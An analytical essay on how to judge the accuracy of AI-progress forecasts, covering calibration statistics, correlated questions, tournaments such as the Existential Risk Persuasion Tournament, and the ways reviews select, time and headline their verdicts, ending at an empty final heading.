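If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 80% of their 80% credible intervals contain the true value. Reviews of AI forecasts rarely have enough questions to check this. Suppose someone gives an 80% interval for each of the seven numerical questions in AI Digest's 2025 survey. If the questions were independent, the chance of capturing exactly k of the answers would be

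C(7, k) × 0.8ᵏ × 0.2⁷⁻ᵏ

where C(7, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of seven. The table compares this forecaster with an overconfident one, whose "80%" intervals really contain the answer 60% of the time.

| Intervals containing the answer | Calibrated forecaster | Overconfident forecaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 or fewer | 3% | 29% |
| 4 | 11% | 29% |
| 5 | 28% | 26% |
| 6 | 37% | 13% |
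| 7 | 21% | 3% |

Three or fewer captures would be fair evidence of overconfidence, since the overconfident forecaster is about nine times as likely as the other to do that badly. But the overconfident forecaster still gets four or more 71% of the time. Both are almost equally likely to get exactly five, so that result doesn't help a reviewer tell them apart.

Probabilities need far more questions. Suppose a forecaster says 60% about many independent events, and 70% of them really happen. The usual formula for the number of events needed to detect this is

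n = [(1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.7 − 0.6)]² ≈ 181

The 1.96 limits the risk of wrongly judging a calibrated forecaster to be miscalibrated to 5%, and the 0.84 limits the risk of missing a real error of this size to 20%. At ten predictions a year, roughly the output of the State of AI Report, collecting the required 180 or so would take 18 years, even if every prediction were given a probability of 60%. Larger errors can be detected with fewer events. The reviewer needs about 20 if 90% of the "60%" events happen, but about 740 if 65% of them do.

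Open Philanthropy (2023) estimated how overconfident forecasters were on an early set of Metaculus AI questions from late 2019 and early 2020, using the set's 23 resolved yes/no questions. On the scale it used, 1 is perfect calibration and lower numbers mean too much caution. The estimate was 0.48, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 1.00, so the forecasters could have been far too cautious or almost perfectly calibrated.

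### Related questions count for less

All these figures assume that the questions are independent, but questions about AI usually aren't, because one strong model can raise several benchmark scores at once. The standard correction replaces the number of questions, n, with an effective number:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here r is the average correlation between the results of two questions, where a result could be whether the forecaster's interval contained the answer. The formula comes from the variance of an average. The average of n independent results has 1/n times the variance of a single result. If the results are correlated, the factor is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n instead. Twelve questions with r = 0.5 therefore give as much information as about two independent ones (12/6.5 ≈ 1.8).

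| Number of questions | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 12 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 8.5 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 180 | 9.5 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

Adding questions soon helps very little, because the effective number of independent questions can never exceed 1/r. Even with r = 0.1, any number of questions is equivalent to at most ten independent ones. Adding years helps much more than adding benchmarks, provided that one year's surprises are unrelated to the next year's. Even then, at 12 questions a year with r = 0.5, a reviewer would need 98 years to collect the equivalent of 181 independent questions.

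OpenAI's o3 announcement midway through the 2025 survey affected several questions. It raised the best reported scores on both FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified. Binksmith and colleagues note that o3's 24% on FrontierMath was already above the median that earlier respondents had forecast for the end of 2025. This suggests that the errors Epoch AI gives for that question, 30% too low before o3 and 10% too high after it, are in percentage points, in which case the median would have jumped from about 11% to about 51%. People who answered after the announcement also gave higher forecasts for RE-Bench, although the best known score on that test had hardly changed.

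Someone who answered in early December and forecast too little progress on both mathematics and coding may have made only one mistake, which was not expecting a model like o3. Treating the two low forecasts as independent errors would then count that mistake twice.

The r in the formula is the correlation between one person's forecast errors on different questions. It is easily confused with the correlation between respondents' forecasts. Binksmith and colleagues found that this second correlation was positive for most pairs of questions, so people who expected high scores on one benchmark tended to expect high revenue or high scores on others. Epoch AI describes something closer to r when it says that models' scores on the five benchmarks are quite correlated, perhaps because they all reflect the same underlying capability. One year of results isn't enough to estimate r, so a reviewer should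 show how the conclusion changes for several plausible values.

Correlation also makes bad scores more common for well-calibrated forecasters. Suppose each of a forecaster's 80% intervals has a 90% chance of capturing the answer in four years out of five, but only a 40% chance in the fifth, when there is a breakthrough. The average is 80%, so she is perfectly calibrated over the long run. But she captures three or fewer of seven answers 14% of the time, compared with 3% if the questions were independent. She will look too cautious in ordinary years and overconfident after a breakthrough.

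### Interval coverage in the 2025 survey

Respondents to the 2025 survey could add an 80% credible interval to each numerical forecast. Epoch AI reports how many of these contained the answer:

| Question | Valid intervals | Share containing the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 111 | 73.0% |
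| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| Combined annualised revenue | 111 | 57.7% |

(The OSWorld figure may predate Epoch AI's correction of that answer.)

The 111 revenue results were not independent, because every interval was a forecast of the same number, the three companies' combined revenue of $30.4 billion. Only 64 intervals contained it. The chance of 64 or fewer successes would be less than one in a million if each interval had an independent 80% chance of containing the answer, but that calculation doesn't apply when one figure decides all the results.

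Suppose all 111 people were perfectly calibrated and gave the same 80% interval. Four times in five, all of the intervals would contain the answer, and otherwise none would. Real respondents disagree with each other, so real shares are less extreme, but calibrated people can still easily produce 57.7% on a single question. The formula for related questions also applies to related people. If the correlation between any two respondents' results is 0.5, 111 intervals provide about as much information as two independent ones.

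More respondents would therefore show more precisely what this group believed, but only more questions would give more evidence about whether such groups are overconfident in general. The average share over the seven questions was 76.7%. Treating each question as one observation gives a 95% confidence interval from about 67% to 87%, which includes 80%. This interval is too narrow if the questions are related, as the benchmarks probably are.

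The results also describe only the people who chose to give intervals, between 35% and 39% of those who answered each question. They might have thought harder than the rest, or they might have been more comfortable with statistics. The survey provides at most seven results for each person, all from the same year.

### Carlini's survey

A reviewer can sometimes find signs of overconfidence before any of the answers are known. In November 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini invited readers of his website to answer some 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. Half were yes/no questions, and for the other half he asked for a range that the reader was 90% sure would contain the answer.

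One of the questions was what share of the other participants the best AI system will have beaten in a well-known programming contest. Carlini (2025) plotted the respondents' ranges and found that no possible answer lay inside more than half of them. At least half of the respondents will therefore be wrong whatever the answer turns out to be, which is five times the 10% error rate they claimed. Anyone unsure could easily have avoided this by answering "0% to 100%".

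The respondents' errors are closely correlated, like those in the 2025 survey, so one such question doesn't quite prove overconfidence. Calibrated people could have 90% of their ranges right overall, with most of their misses on the few questions where they disagree sharply. But if at least half of the ranges miss on more than a fifth of the questions, the overall miss rate must exceed 10%, however correlated the errors are.

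Carlini thinks people were overconfident on all the questions, though he gives the "at most half" result only for the programming question. Some respondents were 90% sure that the most valuable AI companies would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion. On the programming question, some people's ranges ended below 50%. Carlini thinks OpenAI's o1 could probably already beat half the field in some contest when he launched the survey, so these people were probably wrong from the start.

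Carlini saw this overconfidence both in people who expect AGI to put everyone out of work and in people who dismiss language models as a fad. He planned to remind respondents of their forecasts by email every January from 2026 to 2030, and said he might start resolving the clearest questions in 2026. At least half of the programming forecasts must be wrong, and the final answers will show which ones.

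### Earlier tournaments on AI benchmarks

Complaints that forecasters underestimate AI go back several years. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, arranged for forecasters to predict AI scores on several benchmarks in the following years. Sarma and colleagues report that results on some, such as the MATH benchmark of competition problems, fell in the "far right tail" of both AI experts' and superforecasters' predictions. The combined Metaculus forecast and Steinhardt's own forecasts were the best calibrated. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most.

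A larger tournament gave a more mixed result. Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions in 2019, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. It examined where each answer fell within the distribution that Metaculus had forecast. For a calibrated forecaster, answers should be equally likely to fall in any tenth of the distribution. The 69 answers together fitted this pattern.

But the good overall result came partly from errors that cancelled out. Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. It had also slightly overestimated economic indicators, but that error was small enough that it could be chance. A reviewer who reported only the pooled result would have concluded that the forecasts were unbiased, and one who looked only at benchmarks would have concluded that forecasters underestimate AI.

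Some of the overestimates may have little to do with AI. The computing questions were partly about the world's top 500 supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations rather than AI models. The number of new papers over six months can depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions resolved before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so this tournament is a poor guide to how people forecast AI now.

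### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were superforecasters and others were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. Of its 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025. They included four striking results for AI, which Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares with the probabilities that each group had given them. The penalties are logarithmic scores:

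| Result | Superforecasters | Penalty | Domain experts | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 2.38 | 21.4% | 1.54 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 2.63 | 25% | 1.39 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 1.60 | 43.5% | 0.83 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 3.77 | 8.6% | 2.45 |
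| Mean | 9.7% | 2.60 | 24.6% | 1.55 |

If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But the same few language models drove progress on all four tests, and everyone made their forecasts before ChatGPT came out. If the results reflect a single shared surprise, the ratio is closer to 3 to 1.

The institute's percentages are presumably the chances of a result at least as good as the one that occurred. For a calibrated forecaster, such a percentage is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the average penalty is 1. That is a fairer benchmark for the two groups than the 0.69 for saying 50% every time, although both groups' penalties are worse than 0.69. If the four results were independent, a calibrated forecaster would have a 0.8% chance of a total penalty at least as bad as the superforecasters' and a 13% chance of one at least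 as bad as the experts'. If the four were effectively one surprise, those chances would be closer to 10% and 25%. Whether the superforecasters were clearly miscalibrated about AI therefore depends mainly on how closely related the results were.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters were less accurate than experts on AI but more accurate on some other topics, such as climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median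 expert 0.60 million.

In these examples, the superforecasters expected less technological change than the experts did. That made them more accurate than the experts on hydrogen and carbon capture but less accurate on AI. Either group could have come out ahead on a different mix of questions, with no change in forecasting skill.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that always predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. They beat a sample of educated members of the public by a wide margin. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The medians may have done slightly better than the "no change" rule, but showed no sign of beating the trend rule.

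The institute explains that the simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A forecast of "no change" is hard to beat on such questions, but it would have done very badly on the four AI results.

### Whether repeated underestimates show a flaw

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks AI is an exception to what works in other fields. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), he points out that the best AI forecasting systems now equal or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but he says both have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof in September. He also cites the list of underestimates in Todd (2026), *Recent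 AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

According to Alexander, some experts don't agree that there is a problem, and there is a good statistical case for their view. Benchmark scores, company revenue and mathematical proofs all depend on how good the best models are. If the models improve unexpectedly quickly, forecasts will be too low on dozens of questions at once, so a long list of misses may contain only one or two independent surprises. Events given a 5% chance should also happen one time in twenty. The Millennium Prize forecast is strong evidence of a flaw only if other events the same forecasters gave a 5% chance also happen too often.

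A single surprise that affects related questions can explain many misses in one set of forecasts, but it is a weaker explanation for misses in the same direction year after year. Forecasters know the latest results when they make each new forecast, so they can learn from the last surprise. A calibrated forecaster's errors in separate years should be uncorrelated, because she would already have adjusted her forecast if last year's error helped to predict this year's.

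A good forecaster can underestimate progress for a few years running while she works out whether the trend has changed. Suppose she starts with a 10% chance that progress has sped up for good, and that a surprisingly fast year is five times as likely if it has. Her estimate should rise to 36% after one fast year, 74% after two, and 93% after three, so she has little excuse for underestimating progress again in the fourth.

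The record is less consistent than "every year" suggests. In Steinhardt's tournament, machine-learning researchers corrected much of their error by the second year, as someone learning from a surprise would. Superforecasters did not, which is some of the best evidence for a flaw. The four AI results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament add less evidence than four independent results would, because all the forecasts were made in the same few months of 2022.

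In the 2025 survey, the median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. This shows that a group could forecast a year of progress on AI benchmarks without a clear bias, even while it badly underestimated revenue. It doesn't show that forecasters in general had improved, because the survey's respondents mostly expected human-level AI soon.

Forecasts for 2026 were often too low again. Ajeya Cotra, for example, explains in Planned Obsolescence that the long-run trend implied a METR time horizon of slightly under 20 hours at the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours because the trend might have accelerated. The November estimate was close to her 80th percentile. A calibrated forecaster should see a result that high one year in five, so her forecast looks low but not unreasonable.

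The evidence for a lasting flaw is fairly strong for the superforecasters of 2021 to 2023 and weaker for people who follow AI closely. A better test would be to ask the same people similar questions every year and check whether their errors keep the same sign; adding ten more benchmarks in a single year would hardly help.

### From short-run scores to long-run forecasts

People want to know who is good at forecasting next year's AI partly so that they can decide whom to believe about the next few decades. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, accurate forecasters didn't lean towards one view of the long-run risks. The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

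This result doesn't prove that short-run skill is irrelevant, because a participant's score on 38 questions, many of them related, is a noisy measure of skill. If only a quarter of the variation in scores reflected lasting differences in ability, a true correlation of 0.3 between ability and views on risk would appear as 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15. A sample of 169 people would fail to detect a correlation that small about half the time. Even a strong correlation would have shown only what accurate short-run forecasters believe about 2100, not whether they are right.

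The 2025 survey gives a similar result for AGI dates. Respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 did slightly worse on the benchmark questions (an average score of −0.014) than those who expected this later (+0.059). Scores on the leaderboard ran from about −6 to 2. A gap this small could easily be chance, so the benchmark results gave almost no reason to prefer one group's AGI dates over the other's.

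Short-run scoring can even reward forecasters for ignoring a rare catastrophe that will eventually happen. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of* (2023) gives the example of a world with a 2% chance of a catastrophe each year. The first catastrophe takes 50 years on average, and until then people who correctly say 2% score worse than people who predict no catastrophe.

This corrects itself slowly under the logarithmic score. Suppose one forecaster says 2% every year, which is correct, and another says 0.1%. Each year without a catastrophe puts the second forecaster ahead by another 0.019. When the catastrophe comes, the first forecaster gains 3.0 on the second, enough to make up for 156 quiet years. But there is about a two-in-three chance that the first 20 years will be quiet, in which case the worse forecaster will be ahead for all of them.

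According to the same source, "things will change more slowly than you think" may be good advice for the next year and bad advice for the next few decades. Forecasters who learn from short-term questions to expect slower change may not know where their intuition comes from, so they can't tell when to stop trusting it.

A good record may not carry over to other subjects. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that some forecasters earned their reputations by extrapolating straight lines on graphs of AI capabilities, even when the results sounded like science fiction. Nardo's main example is Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. It correctly predicted that text predictors would turn into chatbots and then agents, but its forecasts about politics and culture were mostly wrong. Nardo thinks politics, the economy and culture will increasingly determine how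 AI turns out, so the forecasters with the best records may lose some of their advantage.

The direct way to test long-run forecasts is to keep them until their questions resolve. *Long range subjective probability* tests forecasts that Philip Tetlock collected from specialists in 1988 and 1997 about changes in national borders and which countries would have nuclear weapons. The questions became fully resolvable only in 2022.

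The next large group of questions from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, though many people will probably treat it as a victory for them.

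## How later reviews select what they report

Most people will learn from a review how well these forecasts did. A review can mislead even if every verdict in it is correct, because the reviewer chooses which forecasters to look up, which of their statements to treat as forecasts, which of those forecasts to call settled, when to publish, and which result to put in the headline.

### Choosing the forecasters

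AI Forecast Ledger collects "the loudest public predictions about AI". On 4 September 2026 it listed 11, of which five had settled, one as a hit and four as misses. The misses include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Predictions often become famous because they are surprising, and surprising predictions usually fail, so the 20% hit rate is weak evidence about the accuracy of less prominent forecasters.

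The one hit was an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The ledger credits this to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had bet on it against the AI researcher Paul Christiano. But people can sensibly bet at long odds on things they think unlikely, so winning doesn't show that Yudkowsky expected it to happen.

Reviewing a sceptic gives the opposite impression. Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* covers Zitron, picked as the most widely cited AI sceptic Luu had come across. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026. Readers might conclude from this review alone that AI's critics are too gloomy, or from the ledger alone that its promoters are too excited. Both conclusions could be right, because the reviews cover different people.

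For an earlier review of professional futurists, Luu used Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and looked at predictions old enough to judge. Using someone else's list stops the reviewer from picking people whose records they already know. The sample still isn't representative, because one lucky prediction may have made a futurist well known.

Looking for whoever turned out to be right is riskier, because people can be right by chance. Todd names Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw AI's recent results in mathematics. Schmidt may have had excellent reasons, but if 1,000 people each guess ten coin flips, there is a 62% chance that at least one of them gets all ten right. A respondent quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) makes a similar point about testing AI forecasting systems every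 two weeks: "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance." The rest of Schmidt's forecasts would be better evidence of his skill than the one that got him noticed.

### Choosing the statements

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, predicted that in 2024 GPT-5 would either not come out or be disappointing, and it did not come out that year. According to Todd, Marcus also called Schmidt's forecast about mathematics "pure fantasy". A reviewer could make Marcus look prescient or foolish by quoting only one of these statements.

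Todd's review of his own forecasts involved similar choices. An article he wrote in March 2025 gave rough numbers for the end of 2026, and he now thinks about three were on track and three or four were too slow. He counts as formal forecasts only those he made after joining the LEAP panel in August 2025. For three of these, the outcome was inside his interval, and the other two were much too slow. This count apparently leaves out the 7% chance he gave AI of solving a major mathematical problem by December 2027, which he calls "woefully off". That forecast was a single probability, so it had no interval to fall outside. He discusses it openly, but anyone who repeats only the "three out of five" will report a better record than he claims.

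A prediction can also leave the reviewer a choice of measurements. The State of AI Report predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake its American rivals on "a major leaderboard". It graded this a hit after the Chinese model Kimi K3 came first on a web development leaderboard in July 2026, while noting that the lead was on one type of task. The verdict fits the prediction's wording, but that wording made a hit easier by letting any major leaderboard count. If a Chinese lab had a 10% chance of leading each of ten leaderboards at some point in the year, and these chances were independent, it would have a 65% chance of leading at least one.

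### Why early verdicts lean one way

Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events a 50% chance of happening by the end of the year, and three have happened by the end of June. Those three settle as "yes", but the other seven can't settle as "no" until the year is over. The settled record in June is therefore three out of three, which makes the forecaster look far too cautious.

Three is about what a calibrated forecaster should expect. If an event is equally likely to happen in any month in which it hasn't happened yet, a 50% chance by the end of December implies a 29% chance by the end of June (1 − √0.5). Of ten such events, 2.9 should happen on average by the end of June, and five by the end of December. If none of the other seven happened all year, the forecaster would have been too bold, but the settled record would stay at three out of three until New Year's Eve and then drop to three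 out of ten.

Forecasts of a rising quantity have the same problem. Suppose a company's annualised revenue starts the year at $20 billion and rises by $5 billion a month, to $80 billion at the end of December. Six people forecast the final figure:

| Forecast | When revenue reaches it | Final error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $50 billion | End of June | $30 billion too low |
| $60 billion | End of August | $20 billion too low |
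| $70 billion | End of October | $10 billion too low |
| $90 billion | Never | $10 billion too high |
| $100 billion | Never | $20 billion too high |
| $110 billion | Never | $30 billion too high |

The forecasts average exactly $80 billion, so as a group they are unbiased. But a reviewer who looks in early November sees that revenue has reached or passed three of the forecasts and that none has definitely turned out too high. The reviewer could truthfully report that every forecast settled so far was too low, but this would be true whatever the forecasters had said.

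The 2025 survey's median forecast for SWE-bench Verified turned out too high, but nobody could have known that in October 2025, before the deadline. A forecast that was too low could be proven wrong at any time. Epoch AI reviewed the survey after the deadline, so it could count errors in both directions. It judged that the median forecasts mostly looked "pretty good".

Forecasts of a date can be even more one-sided. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would not solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem until about 2054. When many forecasts give dates decades away, the only ones that can be proved wrong by 2026 are those whose events have already happened, all earlier than predicted. A better test is how likely the researchers thought a solution was by 2026. Someone whose median is 2054 might reasonably have said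 2% or 10%, and the result counts much more heavily against 2%.

This bias works against the optimists on the ledger. The ledger's settled predictions had deadlines in 2021 or 2025, and most were bold claims about what AI would soon do, so the failures of people who set short deadlines are already listed. More cautious forecasters will have to wait years for their successes to count. For example, the AI scientist Yann LeCun's claim that human-level AI is about a decade away is still open, and nobody can count it as correct until most of the decade has passed.

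### Todd's verdict on the forecasts for 2026

Todd published his review on 24 October 2026. His title says that almost everyone underestimated recent AI progress, but most of the forecasts he discusses still had more than two months to run. These are the main numbers:

| Quantity and deadline | Forecast | Level reached | Could the forecast still be too high? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September | No |
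| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% at the end of 2025 | No |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 6 hours (Todd) | Over 3 hours by May | Yes |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July | Only if revenue falls |
| Annualised frontier AI revenue, end of 2026 | $225 billion (Todd) | Not yet settled | Yes |
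| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% | No, the deadline has passed |

The two benchmark misses are large, and they are final because a record score can't fall. In August 2025, Todd expected the best FrontierMath score to reach 32% at the end of 2026, about 16 months later. It was already 40% by the end of December 2025. Most other forecasters had expected even less progress.

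Revenue is slightly less certain because companies can revise it. But Todd puts Anthropic at around $65 billion in September, and adding even the lower figure for OpenAI that month, about $50 billion, gives a total of about $115 billion, so the superforecasters' $90 billion was very probably too low.

Todd says that revenue is the one quantity on which he might have been too optimistic, although he expects the result to fall within his interval. His count of "three inside, two outside" is partly a prediction, because only one of the three inside, the share of work tasks, had passed its deadline. The other two were evidently revenue and the time horizon, and both could still finish below his range. His record would then be two forecasts too low, two too high and one about right, which would give little support to his title.

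The panel's forecasts of the time horizon show how quickly a low forecast can be proved wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the public's median for the end of the year as 3 hours, and METR's measurement of the Mythos preview passed that before the survey closed. The experts' and superforecasters' medians were less than half an hour above the measurement, with more than seven months left, so they were very likely to turn out too low. But a forecast of 30 hours could not have been shown to be too high until the year ended.

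Todd's claim that forecasters were too cautious about benchmarks therefore still holds. If a group's median forecasts are unbiased, about half of the outcomes should exceed them. On FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and revenue, the actual results had passed the typical forecast well before the deadline, and the time horizon had nearly done so or already had. Nothing in November or December can turn these forecasts into overestimates, except a fall in revenue. However, these are only four measures, and they are closely related. The work-task result also supports the claim and doesn't have the timing problem.

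Todd's ranking of the forecasters is only partly settled. Once a score has passed two forecasts, the higher one will be closer to the final result, so Todd can safely say that he beat more cautious forecasters on FrontierMath. It is too early to rank his $225 billion forecast against the superforecasters' $90 billion. The superforecasters will have been closer in dollars if the final figure is below the midpoint of $157.5 billion (assuming that both forecasts cover the same companies).

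The claim that company leaders were only "a little" too optimistic has the weakest support. Todd says that people would have done well to assume that anything the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months, which is up to three times as long as forecast. The leaders also made many of their predictions in interviews, so a reviewer has to decide which remarks count.

One of Todd's comparisons avoids the timing problem. AI 2027 gave its largest company annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, and Anthropic's was around $65 billion that month. Because both figures refer to the same date, the comparison could have shown actual revenue above or below the forecast, and it could be made without waiting until December.

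### Scorecards of *Situational Awareness*

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay has had at least two reviews this year, and they disagree about its biggest mistake. An evaluation from March 2026 called AI revenue the essay's clearest miss, because Aschenbrenner had predicted a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026 and the most generous estimate was $60 billion. The two-year scorecard's only "Wrong" verdict is on open-source AI. The scorecard has no verdict on revenue, though its author notes separately that revenue was behind the forecast.

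The March evaluation assessed Aschenbrenner's mid-2026 forecast about three months before it was due. The evaluators softened their wording after one reader objected that being off by less than a factor of two didn't seem so bad when it wasn't even April. By July, on Todd's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion. The forecast labelled his "clearest miss" therefore came true roughly on time if he meant the whole industry, but was still a miss if he meant a single company.

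It is a mistake to leave out unfinished forecasts while counting those that have already settled, because this makes forecasters look too cautious. Grading unfinished forecasts against today's level, as if growth had stopped, is also a mistake, since it makes forecasters look too bold.

The label "on track" can hide either mistake. The two-year scorecard has three predictions on track, one wrong, two open and two that are too early to grade. A reader could score that as three out of four, or as three out of eight if the open and ungraded ones count. The ledger also had three predictions on track in September, but it leaves them out of its hit rate until they settle. Counting them as hits would raise the rate from 20% to 50%.

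Both reviews also had trouble grading the essay's larger argument. According to the scorecard, concrete predictions are the easiest to grade, so any scorecard will favour numbers over strategic claims that may matter more. One reader of the March evaluation thought the essay's most important claim was that the US and China would enter an AI arms race, and saw no evidence of one. The evaluators agreed that they had given this claim too little attention and added a section on it. But no leaderboard measures whether there is an arms race, and other readers disagreed about how much the progress of Chinese companies counted in Aschenbrenner's favour.

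### What reaches the headline

On 23 February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey report and a shorter blog post about it. In the post, the institute described superforecasters as the most "bullish" group on automated forecasting. Their median prediction was that AI would beat the superforecaster score on ForecastBench by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public.

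Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, complained that the post left out the reasons for respondents' forecasts. Many respondents expected an early AI win partly because of how the test works. The human score comes from a single round in 2024, many questions are about weather, sport and financial data, and AI systems get repeated attempts. A respondent could therefore predict an AI win in 2028 and still think humans would remain better at geopolitical questions.

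The complaint is fair, though the post did say that people debated the milestone's significance. Good Judgment also has a commercial interest in the answer. Readers who saw only the headline number would have learned when superforecasters expected the result but very little about what they thought it would mean.

Todd's headline also leaves out a correct forecast. He notes that most forecasters, including him, rightly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. His evidence therefore shows only that people underestimated AI's abilities and revenue, not its effect on the wider economy.

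### How experts excuse their misses

Reviewers often ask forecasters to explain what went wrong, or are the forecasters themselves. Philip Tetlock studied these explanations in the 1990s. He had asked experts for predictions about world politics, and he questioned them again when the outcomes were clear. Most of those who had been wrong had not seriously changed their views. He found five common defences, which are given here with invented examples for a failed prediction that AI would write nearly all code by a certain date:

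- The conditions for the prediction never held. ("Companies didn't give the models proper access to their code.")
- Something unexpected got in the way. ("It would have happened without the chip shortage.")
- It almost happened. ("One company got to 85%.")
- Only the timing was off. ("It will happen next year.")
- The subject is too unpredictable for one miss to matter. ("Nobody can forecast technology to the month.")

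Experts who in 1988 had expected the Soviet Communist Party to become more authoritarian often said they were almost right, because the hardliners' coup of 1991 nearly succeeded. Some who had expected white minority rule to continue in South Africa said it ended only because of two exceptional leaders, F. W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela.

Tetlock said that any of these defences could be correct. The coup, for example, might have succeeded. But the experts who used the defences most were those who had been most confident and those who strongly preferred quick, definite answers. Experts who strongly defended their failed predictions tended to stay confident, while those who didn't became less sure.

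A reviewer can fairly accept a defence of failed forecasts if the same reasoning is applied to successful ones. A forecaster who gets credit for events that almost happened should lose credit for correct predictions that almost failed. Similarly, if company leaders get up to three times as long for their promises to come true, a cautious forecaster should get the same threefold allowance when things happen early. Todd's FrontierMath forecast would still fail with that allowance, because the score passed 32% in less than a third of the time he expected.

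A review can admit that a prediction's timing was off and still mark it down for the delay. In *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025*, a forecaster gives a C− to their own prediction that several people would get well-paid programming jobs and say publicly that AI did all the work. There was little public discussion of this by the end of 2023, and the forecaster writes that it "took a few more years than I thought it would".

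### Memory of earlier forecasts

Forecasters may not realise that they need an excuse, because they may not remember what they said. If they remember being right, it is hard to persuade them that they were wrong. In *Expert Political judgment*, a summary of Tetlock's later book, Collins notes that many experts claimed to have given the actual outcomes higher probabilities than they had.

Psychologists call this hindsight bias, but the term covers several effects. One appears in memory tests, where people answer a question, learn the correct answer, and then try to recall their own. Someone might guess that we use 30 muscles to talk, learn that the number is 72, and then remember guessing something higher than 30. *Memory load of information encoded amplifies the magnitude of hindsight bias* gives this example and notes that the bias occurs even when people try to ignore the correct answer.

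Other experiments tell people how a story ended and ask what they would have predicted if they hadn't known. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic study of this kind in 1975. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an online atlas of replication attempts, lists three attempts to replicate it. One succeeded, with 890 participants in the relevant experiment, and two failed. One of the failures, a study of 431 people in Brazil, found no difference between the groups in its main test and only a small effect when it combined all the comparisons.

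The evidence about memory is more consistent. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, 399 people recalled how confident they had been before a task. Their memories shifted towards how well they did, by about a third of a standard deviation. *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* also found that people's memories of their expectations moved towards the outcome. However, the same people rated the outcome as *less* foreseeable and less inevitable once they knew it, the opposite of an "I knew it all along" effect.

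Being sure of a memory may not make it more accurate. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* describes a follow-up in which people judged the probability of various outcomes, some from scenarios they had seen before. They gave the true outcome an average probability of 43% if the scenario seemed new. Compared with that, the average was 11 points higher if they recognised the scenario and 25 points higher if they said they remembered their earlier answers exactly. The last result comes from only 36 responses, but it is a good reason to look up a forecast instead of asking the forecaster to recall it.

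### Remedies and their limits

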